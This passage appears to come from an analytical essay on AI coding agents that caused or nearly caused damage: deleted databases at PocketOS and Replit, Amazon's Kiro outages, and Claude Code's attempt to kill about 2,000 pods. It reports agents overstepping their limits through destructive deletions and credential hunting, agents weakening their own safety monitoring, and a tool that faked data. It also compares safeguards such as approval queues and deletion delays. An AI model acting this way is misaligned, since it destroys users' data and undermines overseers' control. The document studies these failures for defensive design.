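By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what he could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and both it and Crane later confirmed that the data was back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

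Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab writes that it now covers the backups too. The two sides still disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token works like a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious.

An approval queue enforced by Railway would have helped here, because Crane had never asked for any deletion. A prompt in the coding tool would have been less reliable. The command identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so a reviewer couldn't have known from it that this was the live database.

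Attestation alone would have added little, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. He needed a way to undo the deletion, which the 48-hour delay now provides. But a delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company whose staff are away for the weekend would also need a notice that reaches someone before then.

### Amazon: two outages and two versions

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, for 13 hours. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app had several outages within about a week. The Financial Times linked AI tools to both the December outage and the March outages. Reuters and Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) relayed its reports. Amazon published a rebuttal each time.

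| | Press reports | Amazon's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in December | Engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A role had the wrong permissions, which could happen with any tool |
| A second AWS outage | Yes, also involving AI tools | "Entirely false" |
| Cause in March | An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
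| New sign-off rule | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes | No such rule |

The two versions of the December outage are compatible, since somebody can give an agent too much access and the agent can then delete an environment. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. So either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had let Kiro act without asking. Neither version establishes which happened, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the approval step failed or was missing. The outage was limited to one service in one region.

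Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer would plausibly have questioned a proposal to delete a system that customers were using, but would have seen the proposal only if the review covered the agent's actions and not just who gets access.

In March, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have, and that it has updated its internal guidance. This was recommend mode in practice, because the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it. That didn't prevent the outage. A packet that showed the age of the wiki page might have helped. A second approver who saw the same advice without its source might also have agreed.

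Other accounts, including Wharton's, treat the senior reviews as fact, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. However, a second Fortune (2026) article reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the internal document, and that the reference to AI was gone from the later one before the meeting.

Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* describes temporary controls that include two-person reviews of code changes and audits of about 335 critical systems. If those reviews apply to all changes, whether written by people or AI, Amazon could have tightened approval considerably and still be right to deny having a special rule for AI.

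### A near miss at Anthropic

During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude Code tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The company's automated reviewer flagged these, and none of them ran.

Anthropic says that in this case and two others, the agent either found a safer approach or checked with the user, so the user may have been asked about the shutdown or may have seen nothing. There was no damage, and Anthropic does not mention any policy change in response. It described the case in the announcement that made the reviewer the default.

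This was an approval queue with a model as the reviewer. It's uncertain whether a person would have done as well. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did worst late in a session, and this session was also long. But an engineer with colleagues' training jobs at stake has more reason to read carefully than the testers had, and a command that affects two thousand pods is hard to overlook. A fixed limit on how many pods an agent can stop in an hour would have blocked the command without anyone having to judge it.

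An automated reviewer might also have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. In March 2026, a month before the deletion, Anthropic described a similar case from its internal log. An agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other credentials. The default rules of Anthropic's automated reviewer forbid this, so a reviewer with the same rules could have stopped the PocketOS agent before it had a token to misuse. It might also have missed the problem, since Anthropic's reviewer missed some real overreach in the company's tests.

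A reviewer needs protection from the agents it watches. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Human review worked in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, where a reviewer rejected an agent's harmful code.

### Two routine changes in November 2026

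Two much larger failures occurred within a day of each other in November 2026. Roda observes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither has any known link to AI, and that in both a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards did not catch.

On November 12, planned maintenance had reduced the capacity of the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, then moved to the same gateways while North American use was at its peak. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the gateways should have handled the load, but a hidden defect in Windows made them stop responding. Software automatically redistributed the traffic. More than 80 percent of the affected gateway servers eventually failed, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect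 Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

Testing should have caught the defect, but the newer servers in production were more vulnerable than those in the test labs, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains. Many customers couldn't reach their mailboxes for almost 24 hours, though in some places the outage was partial or intermittent. The planned repairs run into 2027, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

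An approval queue for the maintenance would have helped little, because the reviewer would have seen an ordinary request under ordinary conditions and approved it. A limit on automatic traffic redistribution, similar to orchestrator's block on repeated database failovers, is more promising. It might have kept some gateways running, but users of the failed gateways would have had no service until an engineer acknowledged the first shift of traffic.

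The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide. Its network contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper lines with fibre and had been installing a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. In its early findings, the FAA traced a flood of data to that site and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

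Roda notes that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the ground stop could have been shorter if L3Harris had located the problem sooner (Associated Press, *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*, 2026).

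The FAA has since switched off the function behind the flood on more than 60 similar routers and stopped installing new ones. L3Harris has promised better monitoring. It blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer says its device worked as the installer had configured it.

Post-action attestation fits this failure best. A named engineer required to check the wider network soon after the installation might have noticed the flood. If the flood started later, a list of that day's changes would still have given L3Harris an obvious place to look. A confirmed commit wouldn't have been enough, because the installer could presumably still reach the new router and would have confirmed the change while the flood spread elsewhere.

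The deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS went beyond what the user had asked for, and a person who saw the exact effect in advance would probably have refused. People had authorised the changes behind the November failures, and were right to do so on the evidence they had. Approval could do little to prevent those failures. They required limits on how far a fault can spread and someone to find it quickly.

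### What case reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how often oversight fails, because people write about the database an agent deleted and not the many it repaired or the bad request an engineer rejected. Vivid losses also get the most attention. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covers an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. A similar loss at an accounting firm might never have become public.

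Larger collections of incidents don't show how often agents cause harm either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. That would be about one action in 5,300 if the agents took a million actions, or one in 5.3 million if they took a billion. Cyera sells software that protects companies from their agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

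Most of the other authors also have a stake in what they report. Crane was in a dispute with Railway and had contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab works for Railway, and much of his post promotes the company's tools for agents. Amazon makes Kiro, and Anthropic chose which of its reviewer's successes to publish. Grigorev blames himself, which makes his account easier to believe, but he could not see what happened inside AWS.

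Early accounts can also be wrong about the damage. Crane wrote his post while he believed that three months of bookings were gone, and it drew more than 6.8 million views. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, still records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. Anyone who estimates the harm from agents by counting such entries will include losses that were later reversed.

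Hindsight affects any judgement about which design would have helped, including those made here. Once the bad action is known, it's easy to name a check that would have stopped it, but that check would also have applied to every harmless request. Grigorev's new rule would have saved his database, but it requires him to review every Terraform plan and run every command himself. He wrote his account soon after the incident, so it can't cover how much time this will take over a year or whether he will still read the plans as closely by the end of it.
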